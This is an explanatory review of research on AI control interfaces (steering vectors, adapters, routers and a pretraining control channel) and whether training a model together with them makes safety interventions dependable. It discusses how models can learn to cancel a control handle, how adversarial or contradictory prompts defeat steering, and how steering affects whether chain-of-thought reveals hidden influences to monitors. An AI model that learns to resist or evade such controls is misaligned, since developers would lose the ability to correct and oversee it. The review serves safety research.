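# Does training a model together with its control interface make later interventions more dependable?

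## What is a control interface, and what would make one dependable?

A control interface lets a developer change how a language model behaves without retraining it. It might be a list of numbers that the developer adds to the model's internal state, a small set of extra weights that can be switched off, a component that selects which parts of the network run, or a separate input channel for settings instead of text. Developers want these interfaces partly for safety. A finished model may turn out to flatter its users or contain more virology knowledge than its developers want the public to have, and retraining it is slow and expensive.

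Writing instructions into the prompt takes even less work. However, *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same input, so it can mistake one for the other. Anyone who supplies text can therefore try to override the developer's instructions, whereas a handle inside the network is harder for a user to influence.

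Most developers who use a control interface fit it to a model that has already finished training. They could instead use co-training, which means updating the model's own weights while the interface is present, so that the weights adapt to it. Co-training can make the interface work better because the model has practice with it, but the model can also stop working well without the interface or learn to ignore it. Telling these outcomes apart takes some technical tools.

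### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its weights are numbers learned during training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each token it processes. Most control interfaces work on these activations, while retraining changes the weights.

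Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. The layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector of numbers for each token. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) set out this picture, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write it as a sum. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the stream after layer ℓ is

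hℓ = h₀ + (everything that attention modules and MLPs have added up to layer ℓ),

where h₀ represents the input token. No module overwrites the stream. Each one takes the current total, computes something from it and adds the result.

A vector that a developer adds at layer 13 remains in the total that later layers receive, so a small addition can influence all later computation. But a later layer can also cancel the vector by adding its opposite. Training does not particularly favor this cancellation if the developer adds the vector only after the weights are fixed, but it might if the vector is present during training.

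### Steering vectors

The simplest interface is a steering vector, also known as a control vector. The developer picks a layer, takes the activation h at that layer, and replaces it with

h′ = h + αv.

Here v is a direction associated with some trait or topic, and α sets how far to push the model in that direction. A positive α moves the model towards the trait and a negative α moves it away. An α of zero leaves the model unchanged.

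Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, computed the vector v from a single pair of prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. With this vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with a compliment. They compared their vectors to "virtual bias terms", since a bias in a neural network is also a constant added whatever the input. In GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers, adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

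One pair of prompts differs in many ways besides the one intended, so researchers now usually average over many. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives the standard recipe, known as difference in means. Take N questions, each with an answer that shows the behaviour and an answer that doesn't. Record the activation aᵢ⁺ for the first answer to question i and aᵢ⁻ for the second. Then

v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻).

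Averaging tends to cancel random differences between the answers but keeps consistent ones, including unwanted ones such as one set of answers being longer. Variants of the method also differ in where they add the vector. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), the single-pair method adds it at one token position, while the many-pair method, contrastive activation addition, adds it at every position during generation. Inference-time intervention, a method aimed at truthfulness, shifts only the outputs of attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention module).

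A developer can also find v by optimisation, adjusting it until the steered model produces the desired text. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*. They train v and α together, which they call "joint training", but they don't change the language model's weights, so their method isn't co-training in the sense used here.

Sparse autoencoders are another source of directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Its encoder assigns each dictionary entry, or feature, a strength of zero or more. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by that strength and adds up the results. The training loss penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total strength of the active features, and the second penalty keeps most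 features at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. Many had a recognisable subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and could serve as steering directions. The rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variation in the real ones, so the dictionaries could have missed up to 35%. A developer who wants to control a particular behaviour may find no feature for it.

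### Adapters and routers

A steering vector adds the same thing at every position, whatever the text. An adapter, a small set of added weights, can respond to the input. The most common type is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a large weight matrix W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ frozen and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it:

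h = W₀x + BAx.

The product BA has the same shape as W₀, but its rank is low, so it can only change the output along a few directions. If W₀ is a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, it holds about 151 million numbers, while A and B at rank 4 together hold 98,304. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model's exact behaviour. After training, the developer can keep BA separate, scale it up or down, or merge it into W₀ for speed and later subtract it to recover the original W₀.

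A router controls which computations happen. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many smaller networks, called experts, in place of a single MLP, and each token passes through only a few of them. The router multiplies the token's activation h by a matrix to get a score for each expert, keeps the k experts with the highest scores, and mixes their outputs with weights that depend on the scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available model, has 48 layers with 128 experts each and uses eight experts per token in each layer.

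Designers add routers to these models for efficiency, but a router can also serve as a control. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, added a constant to the score of one chosen expert in each of several layers and let the router select as usual. In one test, the input was Python code ending in a colon, after which the model would normally write a type such as "float". Promoting the experts that colons in clock times tend to use raised the share of digits in the output from 0.087 to 0.792. Promoting random experts by the same amount gave a share of 0.018, so the effect came from the choice of experts and not from disturbance in general. However, the intervention put the network in an unusual situation, because the promoted experts got a mixing weight of about 0.96, while an expert that ranks top naturally gets about 0.42.

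### Four ways of combining a model with an interface

What matters for co-training is which numbers change during training, and whether the interface is present when they do. There are four main arrangements.

Most commonly, the developer fits the interface to a frozen model. Examples include difference-in-means vectors, optimised vectors and score changes in a router. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual work as finding out how the model represents a concept, then using that knowledge to change the representation. Because the model was trained without the interface, it may not have a representation that the interface can control well.

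An adapter on a frozen backbone gives the developer more options because the adapter can learn new behaviour from data, but the backbone's weights still don't adjust to the adapter. LoRA, as Hu and colleagues designed it, is the standard example.

Co-training in the strict sense changes the model and the interface together. Castillo and colleagues do this from the start of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. They give their model a separate channel that carries a coarse description of the upcoming text, built from sparse autoencoder features. The part of the network that generates text can read this channel but can't change it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) build small extra MLP modules into a model, one for each sensitive subject, and let text on each subject update that subject's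 module. At deployment, a developer can ablate a module, or remove it from the computation, to remove what the model knows about that subject. The study also includes a version that adds LoRA adapters to a base model after its main training, which allows an unusually direct comparison between co-training and adapters.

The last arrangement also changes the model's weights while an intervention is present, but the developer plans from the start to remove the intervention. The best-known example is preventative steering, which adds a fixed vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller dataset) so that the weights don't learn that trait. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) write the training-time activation as h + εv, which is the steering equation with ε as the strength.

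Results from these arrangements are hard to compare because the interfaces differ in more than whether they were co-trained. A steering vector for GPT-2-XL is 1,600 numbers, while the control channel of Castillo and colleagues runs through an encoder with the same depth and width as the network that generates the text. If the second steers better than the first, the cause could be co-training, but it could also be the interface's size, different training data or more computation. The most careful studies use matched comparisons. Castillo and colleagues trained a smaller pair of models with the same recipe and number of parameters, and Roland and colleagues held the number of active parameters equal. Without such a match, a difference between two interfaces is weak evidence about joint training.

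### What dependable means

"Dependable" covers at least seven properties, and an interface can do well on some while failing others.

The obvious thing to measure is the size of the intervention's effect. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measures it with questions that have two possible answers, one of which shows the target behaviour. The paper calculates the model's raw score for that answer minus its score for the other, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fits a straight line to these differences. The slope of the line is the steerability. A slope of 2 means that each unit of strength adds 2 to the score difference, which multiplies the odds of the target answer by about 7.4.

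Such a number needs a baseline, because any large enough intervention changes a model's output. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random vectors of the same length as the steering vector, much as Athmaram and colleagues used random experts. The number also depends on whether one measures the model's probabilities or the text it writes. When Athmaram and colleagues promoted experts associated with money, the model's probability of choosing a money word next rose to 3.6 times the level under random experts. But the text it then wrote contained no more money words than before, so measuring only the probabilities would have made the intervention look effective.

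Consistency across inputs needs a separate measure because an average can also hide failures on individual inputs. A vector that makes a model more honest in nine conversations and less honest in the tenth can still have a good average. Tan and colleagues compute the slope for each question and call an input anti-steerable if its slope is negative, meaning that the vector pushes the model in the wrong direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reports that steering frozen models works on average but unevenly from one input to the next. For a safety intervention, the inputs where steering fails are arguably the ones that matter most.

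Interventions can also have side effects, and pushing hard enough along any direction degrades the text. A fair comparison therefore measures how much an interface changes the target behaviour while keeping harm to everything else tolerable. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tries a range of strengths and chooses the feasible one with the largest gain in the target behaviour. It also reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical length of the residual stream. Raw values of α are hard to compare across models, because a vector of length 10 is half the length of a stream of length 20 but only a twentieth of one of length 200. For interventions during training, Grant and colleagues measure a different side effect. They mix a harmless habit, writing in capital letters, into the data that carries the unwanted trait, and check how much of the habit the model still picks up.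 If an intervention blocks both, it has interfered with learning in general.

Interfaces might improve on prompts most clearly by continuing to work when the input opposes them. In a mild test, the input includes an instruction that contradicts the intervention. Tan and colleagues extract a vector in one prompt setting, apply it in another, and divide its steerability by that of a vector extracted directly in the second setting. A result of 1 means that the two vectors steer equally well. In a harsher test, used by Castillo and colleagues, an adversary searches for inputs that defeat the control. An interface can pass the first test and fail the second, because an ordinary contradictory request is much easier to withstand than an input optimised to defeat the control.

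Developers also update models, and customers fine-tune them. Barez and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder trained on one checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) works less well on another, and that features can keep drifting after their meaning has settled. A steering vector computed before an update may no longer represent the same concept afterwards. If an intervention was meant to remove a capability, further training can bring it back. Roland and colleagues test for this by fine-tuning the model on about half a million tokens from the removed subject and measuring how much of the capability returns. An interface therefore survives further training if its controls still work or, where it was used to remove a capability, if that capability stays removed.

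Removing the interface from a frozen model, by setting α to zero or subtracting BA, restores the original model exactly. A co-trained model has no original to restore. Its weights were learned with the interface present, so without it the model may behave in ways that nobody has trained or tested. The natural comparison is a second model trained in the same way but without the interface. For a module that holds a sensitive subject, the comparison is a model that never saw text on that subject.

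The last property, the effect on other interventions, gets the least attention. Most interfaces share a single residual stream, so they can interfere with each other. For example, a steering vector changes h, from which the router computes its scores, so a vector meant to alter tone may also alter which experts run. If the router's matrix is W, the steered scores are W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv, which equal the unsteered scores whenever Wv is zero. Athmaram and colleagues cite a steering method that restricts its changes to directions where this holds. Co-training raises a similar concern on a longer timescale, since a model that has adapted to one vector might respond differently to all of them.

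### A toy example

How can training with an interface produce a model that needs it, or one that ignores it? A model with a single output is enough to show this. What follows is an illustration, and no real network is this simple. Let

output = b + g·a·z.

The term b is what the weights produce on their own, and g is how strongly the network responds to the handle. The handle has strength a = 4, and z is 1 when the intervention is on and 0 when it's off. Training adjusts b to bring the output as close as possible to a target, and it adjusts g too unless the developer fixes it.

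Suppose the intervention is always on, the target is 10 and g is fixed at 1. The handle supplies 4, so training sets b to 6. If the handle is removed, the output drops to 6. This is an example of dependence, which means that behaviour shifts or degrades when the interface is removed.

Now suppose the handle is on at random half the time, the target is 10 either way, and training can adjust g. When the handle is off, the output is b, so b must be 10. When it is on, the output is 10 + 4g, which must also be 10, so g goes to zero. This is resistance, in which the model learns to cancel the handle, so the handle does nothing when a developer turns it later.

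In the final case, the intervention is still on half the time, but the target is 13 when it's on and 10 when it's off. Then b is still 10, and 10 + 4g must equal 13, so g is 0.75. The handle works, and the model still meets its target without it. In a real network, the rest of the model's behaviour should also stay intact while the handle is on. An interface that works and leaves that behaviour intact has the model's tolerance.

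| Training | Target on / off | Learned b | g | Output on / off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 10 / never off | 6 | 1 (fixed) | 10 / 6 |
| On half the time | 10 / 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 / 10 |
| On half the time | 13 / 10 | 10 | 0.75 | 13 / 10 |

The second and third rows describe the same model and the same handle, active for the same share of training. They differ only in the target paired with the intervention, and that determines whether the handle works. We can therefore infer very little about whether an interface will work just from its presence during training.

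The result also depends on which parameters training can change. If g stays fixed at 1 in the second row, training can't cancel the handle's effect, so b settles at a compromise of 8, and the output is 12 with the handle on and 8 with it off. If g is free in the first row, training has no unique answer, because any b and g with b + 4g = 10 fit equally well. If both start from zero, plain gradient descent, which adjusts each number in proportion to its influence on the error, ends with b at about 0.6. Removing the handle then drops the output from 10 to about 0.6.

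Whether such a drop is a fault depends on what the output represents. If the 10 measures an unwanted trait in the training data, a fall to 6 on removal is a benefit, and preventative steering aims for this. Roland and colleagues want removing a module to take away a subject, so text on that subject always passes through its module during training, as in the first row with g free. They also limit how often such text may update the shared weights, which in the toy model means holding b back so that more of the knowledge ends up in g. On general text, they switch on a randomly chosen module part of the time and leave the target unchanged, as in the second row. There they want g near zero, so that general ability holds up whether or not a module is present. The channel of Castillo and colleagues resembles the third row. Its signal describes the upcoming text, so different signals go with different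 targets, and the model predicts better if it uses them.

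## How dependable is steering when the model stays frozen?

Fitting a vector to a finished model takes much less compute than retraining the model. Co-training is therefore worth the extra compute only if frozen-model steering fails in ways that a better vector can't fix. Early demonstrations, such as the wedding vector for GPT-2-XL, reported averages and gave little detail about failures on individual inputs. In 2024, Tan and colleagues were the first to measure those failures systematically.

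### How often vectors push the wrong way

The study used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's persona or attitudes, such as whether it believes that humans are watching it. For each set, 40% of the questions were used to build a steering vector and 50% to test it. The models were Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, which are old and small by today's standards. In every set, the vector's effect varied widely from question to question, and on some questions it moved the model away from the target answer. In several sets, this happened on nearly half of the questions.

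Some of this variation came from the format of the questions. Each question labelled its two answers A and B, and the researchers randomised which letter stood for the target behaviour. Some vectors still worked much better when the target answer was B, and others when it was A. Randomising should keep the letter out of the average difference, but the model's response to the vector can still depend on the letter.

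Changing the prompt disrupted steering less than one might expect. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, then compared how steerable each set was before and after. The rank correlation (where 1 means the sets keep exactly the same order) was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. However, vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a concern for safety because a developer most needs steering when a prompt has pushed the model away from its normal behaviour.

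The same sets of questions tended to be steerable in both models, with a correlation of 0.769 under the original prompts and 0.586 under the changed ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, not the model. But neither model was trained with steering vectors, and both may represent the same behaviours badly, so we can infer little from their agreement about whether such training would help.

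### What predicts whether a vector works

The choice of prompts for building a steering vector doesn't matter much. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven prompt types. All seven produced vectors that worked on average but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. No type was clearly best, even though the vectors often pointed in different directions.

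Agreement among the training examples was more informative. Braun and colleagues found that difference-in-means vectors steer better when the differences being averaged point in similar directions. The average then represents the examples well. If half the differences point north and half point east, the average points north-east, a direction no example follows. In a thesis covering 36 datasets on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Braun also found that steering is more reliable when the activations for the two kinds of answer separate cleanly along the vector. Braun's explanation is that a single straight direction is too simple to capture some behaviours.

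Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, turned this idea into a forecast and tested it on six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Their best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative activations).

Here μ is the steering vector, and the positive and negative activations come from answers with and without the behaviour. The ratio is high when the two groups are far apart compared with the spread within each group. Across 38 datasets on persona, truthfulness and safety, the ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation. The correlation was 0.74 after controlling for the layer and also 0.74 after controlling for the dataset, although the rank correlation after controlling for the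 dataset was only 0.56.

To investigate why separation might predict steering, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations from a known "true" direction mixed with other features. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the computed vector matched the true direction. It was only weakly related to the number of other active features and unrelated to how much those features overlapped. A low ratio may therefore mean that the vector matches the true direction poorly. But the artificial data always contained a true direction, so the experiment can't represent a model without one. The results on real models are also correlations from multiple-choice questions, and they don't show whether a well-separated vector harms the fluency of longer text.

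Some interference would remain even with perfect data. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) notes that a space with d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more than d concepts as directions, some of those directions must overlap, so steering along one also shifts others. The paper also cites evidence that separability estimates don't always match how well steering works.

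A developer could instead wait until generation has started to predict whether steering will work. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) collected 1.4 million steered outputs covering 150 concepts and trained a classifier to predict success from the model's activations during the first few steps of each output. The classifier had a macro-F1 score of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect, on concepts absent from its training data. This could let a developer stop many bad answers early, but a safety system that relied on it would still miss many failures.

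### New tasks and several vectors at once

A safety intervention has to work on tasks that its developer didn't use to build it, and probably alongside other interventions. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, 2026) tested both requirements with 36 writing-style vectors on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each vector, they searched for the layer and strength that expressed the style most strongly while keeping the text coherent. Even then, some styles barely appeared. Vectors for bullet points, formal tone and step-by-step structure worked well in both models, while those for rhyme and screenplay format worked badly in both. Chat models already tend to use the successful styles, which affect the whole text.

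Subbiah and colleagues built the vectors from short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, and then applied them to summaries and emails. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries, although tweet style became stronger. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the researchers also changed both the AI judge and the rating scale.

Their comparison of pairs of vectors kept the original questions and judge, so its results are easier to interpret. They tried five ways of applying two vectors at once, and all five lowered the average style score by at least 15 points out of 100 compared with using each vector alone. Methods that kept more of the style usually produced worse text. With Qwen, applying each vector at its own best layer lowered the style score by 27 points and left a coherence score of 40.5, while averaging the two vectors at layer 16 kept coherence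 at 97.0 but lowered the style score by 40 points. The researchers then combined up to four vectors on the summaries and emails, and most methods left no measurable style once all four were in use. Better tuning might recover some of the lost style, but every added vector makes tuning harder. Developers who want separate controls for honesty, flattery and dangerous knowledge could run into the same problem, though safety traits may not combine exactly as writing styles do.

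Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, studied a trait more relevant to safety, which is whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. People who monitor a model's reasoning need this disclosure. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. A steering vector reliably raised the rate of mentions in only the largest of three models, Gemma-3 12B. The rate rose by 0.26 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 0.10 on the reasoning puzzles of BBH, and 0.07 on the graduate science questions of GPQA. On MMLU, the vector also cut the share of hint-following answers whose reasoning left out the hint from 31% to 5%.

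These are net gains, so they don't show reversals like those Tan and colleagues found. On GPQA with the professor hint, steering made 22% of Gemma-3 12B's answers start mentioning the hint and another 16% stop, a net gain of 6 points.

Where steering worked at all, a vector built from one kind of hint worked about as well on another kind as a vector built for it, and the same held across datasets. The effect depended far more on the setting in which the vector was applied than on where the vector came from. Across datasets, a transferred vector's effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the test dataset's own vector, but only at 0.22 with its effect on the dataset it was built from. Some of the first correlation comes from measuring both effects on the same questions. With separate halves of the questions it was 0.75, though part of that fall reflects the smaller samples. Nguyen and colleagues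 also tried four ways of building the vector, and on MMLU all four gave gains between 0.24 and 0.28.

### How far better vectors can go

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing many interfaces on the same frozen models. It covers 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, drawn from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. The steered model must follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in the concept. An AI judge gives the response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero overall, so a method can't score well by repeating the concept and ignoring the instruction.

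Steering did poorly in the first results. Averaged over two sizes of Gemma-2, a well-written prompt scored 0.894, the best steering method, ReFT-r1, scored 0.543, and difference in means scored 0.239. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which finds its vector by optimisation, alongside the benchmark. Two later methods considerably narrowed the gap with prompting without changing the model's weights.

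One of them is PrOSV, by Bao and colleagues, which learns the direction v and the strength α together. Earlier methods learned a direction and then searched for a good strength by generating hundreds of responses for each vector. Learning both at once is delicate because only their product, αv, affects the model. Bao and colleagues worked out how the two should scale with the model's width n, the number of entries in its residual stream. If one learns faster, the other must learn proportionally slower, and α should start at a multiple of √n (√n is 48 for Gemma-2-2B). PrOSV also adds its vector at only four prompt tokens, two at the start and two at the end, and the effect reaches later tokens through attention.

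PrOSV scored higher than prompting on Gemma-2-2B (0.803 against 0.698) and Qwen2.5-32B (1.102 against 1.060), but lower on Gemma-2-9B (0.905 against 1.075). Learning the steering strength accounts for only part of these results. For vectors applied at every token and trained to predict the desired text, learning the strength raised scores by 0.073 on the 2B model, 0.033 on the 9B model and 0.121 on the 32B model. With a training objective based on preferences between responses, the gains on the 2B and 32B models were smaller, and the 9B score fell slightly.

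Steering with PrOSV also harms the model's other abilities, which the AxBench score doesn't measure. Qwen2.5-32B solved 97% of a set of school mathematics problems without steering, but 79% when PrOSV steered it towards an unrelated concept. It solved 93% when a prompt asked for the concept instead, and 7% when a vector was applied at every token. In these tests, the methods that did less harm were generally easier to override. When users' instructions asked the model to leave the concept out, prompting was the easiest to override, and vectors applied at every token at full strength were the hardest.

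*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to produce the steering vectors. This network takes a description of the desired behaviour, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", along with the frozen model's activations on the user's prompt, and outputs a vector for that prompt. It was trained on about 16,000 descriptions and can handle descriptions that were not in its training data. The table gives scores for Gemma-2-9B, with every vector added at layer 20.

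| Method | What the developer fits | AxBench score |
|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, familiar concepts | A network that generates vectors | 1.091 |
| Prompting | Nothing | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer, new concepts | A network that generates vectors | 0.934 |
| PrOSV | One vector and its strength | 0.905 |
| ReFT-r1 | One vector | 0.630 |
| LoRA | An adapter | 0.602 |
| Difference in means | One vector, by averaging | 0.322 |
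| Sparse autoencoder | Nothing new; picks an existing feature | 0.191 |

Prompting scored 1.091 on the separate test set of new concepts, so HyperSteer matched it only on concepts from its training data. Much of HyperSteer's success came from fitting the vector to the prompt, as a version that saw only the description scored 0.633 on new concepts. This supports Braun's view that one fixed direction is often too simple.

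HyperSteer is also a much larger interface than a vector. Sun and colleagues build it from a copy of the frozen model with the last layers removed, and the largest copy they tested for Gemma-2-2B kept 20 of the 26 layers. HyperSteer's size and training data may therefore explain part of its lead over a single vector.

AxBench is a limited guide to safety because it measures whether a method can add a topic to an answer, while safety developers more often want to remove something or keep a behaviour constant. Its concepts also tend to be particular words and phrases rather than abstract traits such as honesty.

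### Is the vector at fault, or the model?

When steering fails, the vector may be poor, or the model may have no usable representation of the concept for any vector to act on. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, offers a way to tell which. A language model ends with an output matrix that turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token. Billa applies this matrix to the activation at each intermediate layer and records how often the correct answer gets the highest score. Billa also trains a small network to adjust the activation before applying the matrix, which can reveal information that the matrix alone misses.

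If the matrix alone often finds the answer, a simple difference-in-means vector should work. For questions about continents, for example, steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 on Llama-3.1-8B. If only the small network finds the answer, the layer contains the information, but in a form that a simple vector can't push towards the output. A different layer or a more flexible method may help. On Gemma-2-2B, a vector from London to Paris had no effect at the middle layer, where developers usually steer, but at layer 22 it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". If neither finds the answer, Billa argues, that layer doesn't represent the concept and no steering method can work there.

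Across 24 pairs of concepts and five models, the matrix's best score at any layer predicted the effect of steering, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. Concepts that scored near zero on both measures inflate these figures. Without them, the correlation was about 0.5 on two of the smaller models, though at least 0.84 on larger ones. The tests covered only one-token answers. Billa didn't try every method, so the claim that no method can work is an inference from the measurements.

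Billa's results also qualify the work on separability. A trained classifier could tell the two groups of activations apart with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. A direction that separates two groups is therefore useful for steering only if the rest of the network uses it to produce the output.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows, for five traits in two models, that many vectors pointing in different directions produce the same behaviour. A single vector that works therefore doesn't show where the model represents the concept, and one that fails doesn't prove that the concept is missing. Trying several methods gives stronger evidence. When Nguyen and colleagues applied their four kinds of vector to Gemma-3 4B, all four had almost no effect, although similar vectors worked on the 12B model.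 This suggests that the problem was either the smaller model or the choice of layer, which was the same for all four methods.

A bad layer, a badly chosen strength or an average contaminated by answer letters is a fault in the vector, and developers can fix it while the model stays frozen. A missing concept, or one too entangled with others to move separately, is a fault in the model's representation, and only this kind calls for changing the weights. (Some models also return to the original question partway through an answer while the vector is still on, which is a different problem again, because the vector did take effect at first.)

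This distinction makes it harder to show that co-training helps. HyperSteer scores more than three times as high as difference in means on the same frozen model, so a co-trained interface that beats difference in means may only have overcome faults in the vector. Castillo and colleagues include frozen-model baselines in their pretraining study, and what their results can show about co-training depends partly on how strong those baselines are.

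## Does a control channel built in during pretraining steer better and hold under pressure?

Researchers were building controls into pretraining before steering vectors existed. CTRL, a 2019 language model, learned from text paired with control codes, such as the web address or forum the text came from, so users could pick a code to get that kind of text. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues labelled segments of pretraining text as good or bad, then prompted the finished model for good text. This reduced undesirable output, even under adversarial prompts, and the model kept its other abilities.

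Developers have to choose such labels before training starts, and adding one later means pretraining the model again. Castillo and colleagues, who describe their work as part of this line of research, tried to avoid the problem with a set of labels broad enough to cover almost any topic.

### From features to a control channel

The researchers started with a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-3-4B, an openly available model from Google. Of its 65,536 features, they kept 16,261 that were neither too rare nor too common and that a language model judged to be consistent and meaningful. They then grouped features with similar descriptions and selected the groups that best covered the training text. MANCELLE-3B, the larger of their two models, has 844 of these groups, called conditioning units, which together contain 7,208 features.

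Castillo and colleagues split the training documents into segments of about 256 tokens and recorded the roughly 100 units active in each. A segment's control signal lists a random number of its most active units, marked as present, and usually some inactive ones, marked as absent. The numbers vary so that the model doesn't rely on a particular list length.

A 27-layer encoder processes the signal, and a 27-layer decoder generates the text. Every decoder layer receives the encoder's output through cross-attention, which works like ordinary attention but takes its information from another network. No information flows from the decoder to the encoder.

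During ordinary use, nobody can label text that doesn't exist yet, so the model also has to produce signals for itself. An extra output layer predicts which units will be active in the next segment, and the training loss combines the two tasks:

L = L_text + 0.1 × L_features.

Here L_text is the usual error in predicting the next token, and L_features is the error in predicting the next segment's units. While generating, the model uses its own prediction of the units as the signal for the following segment. To steer it, a developer blends that prediction with a chosen combination of units, at a strength from 0 to 6. At 0 the model uses only its own prediction, and at 6 it uses only the developer's combination.

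The developer can compute the combination by taking the difference in means between 72 examples that contain the concept and 72 that don't, using units instead of activations. Alternatively, a small network can translate a one-sentence description into units. Castillo and colleagues trained this network once, on concepts they didn't use for testing.

### Why the model learns to read the channel

Suppose the training text comes from Wikipedia and Reddit, and f stands for the source. An ordinary model has to guess f from the text so far:

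p(next token | context) = Σ_f p(next token | context, f) × p(f | context).

The last factor is the model's estimate of f from the context, and whoever writes the context can change it. A few sentences in the style of Reddit may be enough to make the model continue in that style. A model that receives f through a separate channel doesn't need to estimate it, so the context can't influence the model in this way.

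But a model could receive f and ignore it. To see why training discourages this, let C be the context, Y the next segment and F the control signal, and let H stand for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A model that ignores the signal can't get its average loss on a segment below H(Y|C). A model that uses the signal can get down to H(Y|C,F). The gap between them is the conditional mutual information:

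I(Y;F|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,F).

This is the information about the coming text that the signal contains and the context lacks. Suppose that, given the context, the next segment is equally likely to be about cooking or football. If the signal identifies the topic, it provides one bit of information, and a model that ignores it has one bit of extra loss. If the context already revealed the topic, the signal would add no information, and using it would not lower the model's loss.

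In ordinary documents, the context often reveals the topic. Castillo and colleagues therefore spliced their training data, cutting it at 15% of the boundaries between segments and shuffling the continuations, so that an article about football might turn to cooking. At these boundaries, only the control signal indicates the change. The units marked as absent are those that would have been most active in the original continuation, so the model is trained to follow the control channel when the context points elsewhere.

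In a smaller-scale experiment, splicing made the model 12.2% more steerable at full strength and left its fluency unchanged. Splicing made no clear difference to how well steering withstood adversarial prompts. Castillo and colleagues suspect that all the models followed instructions too poorly for the adversarial instructions to have much effect.

A model whose loss falls below H(Y|C) must be using the channel, but it may still not follow a signal that conflicts with a hostile prompt. The channel also gives the model no advantage in ordinary use, because the model then predicts the signal from the context, so the signal adds no information. Training does, however, produce a decoder whose output depends on the channel.

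After pretraining, Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 1.25 million conversations. In 361,000 of them, another language model had written the reply around a randomly chosen theme without naming it, and the control channel received the units found in that reply. MANCELLE-3B was therefore trained with steering in both phases, which makes it harder to say how much pretraining contributed.

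### Steering without an adversary

The evaluation uses 100 concepts from AxBench, with ten instructions for each. The scores below are the AI judge's ratings from 0 to 2 for the concept alone, so they aren't comparable with the overall AxBench scores in the previous section. The judge gave the same concept rating as a human 60% of the time, while two humans gave the same rating 54% of the time, so small differences in score mean little.

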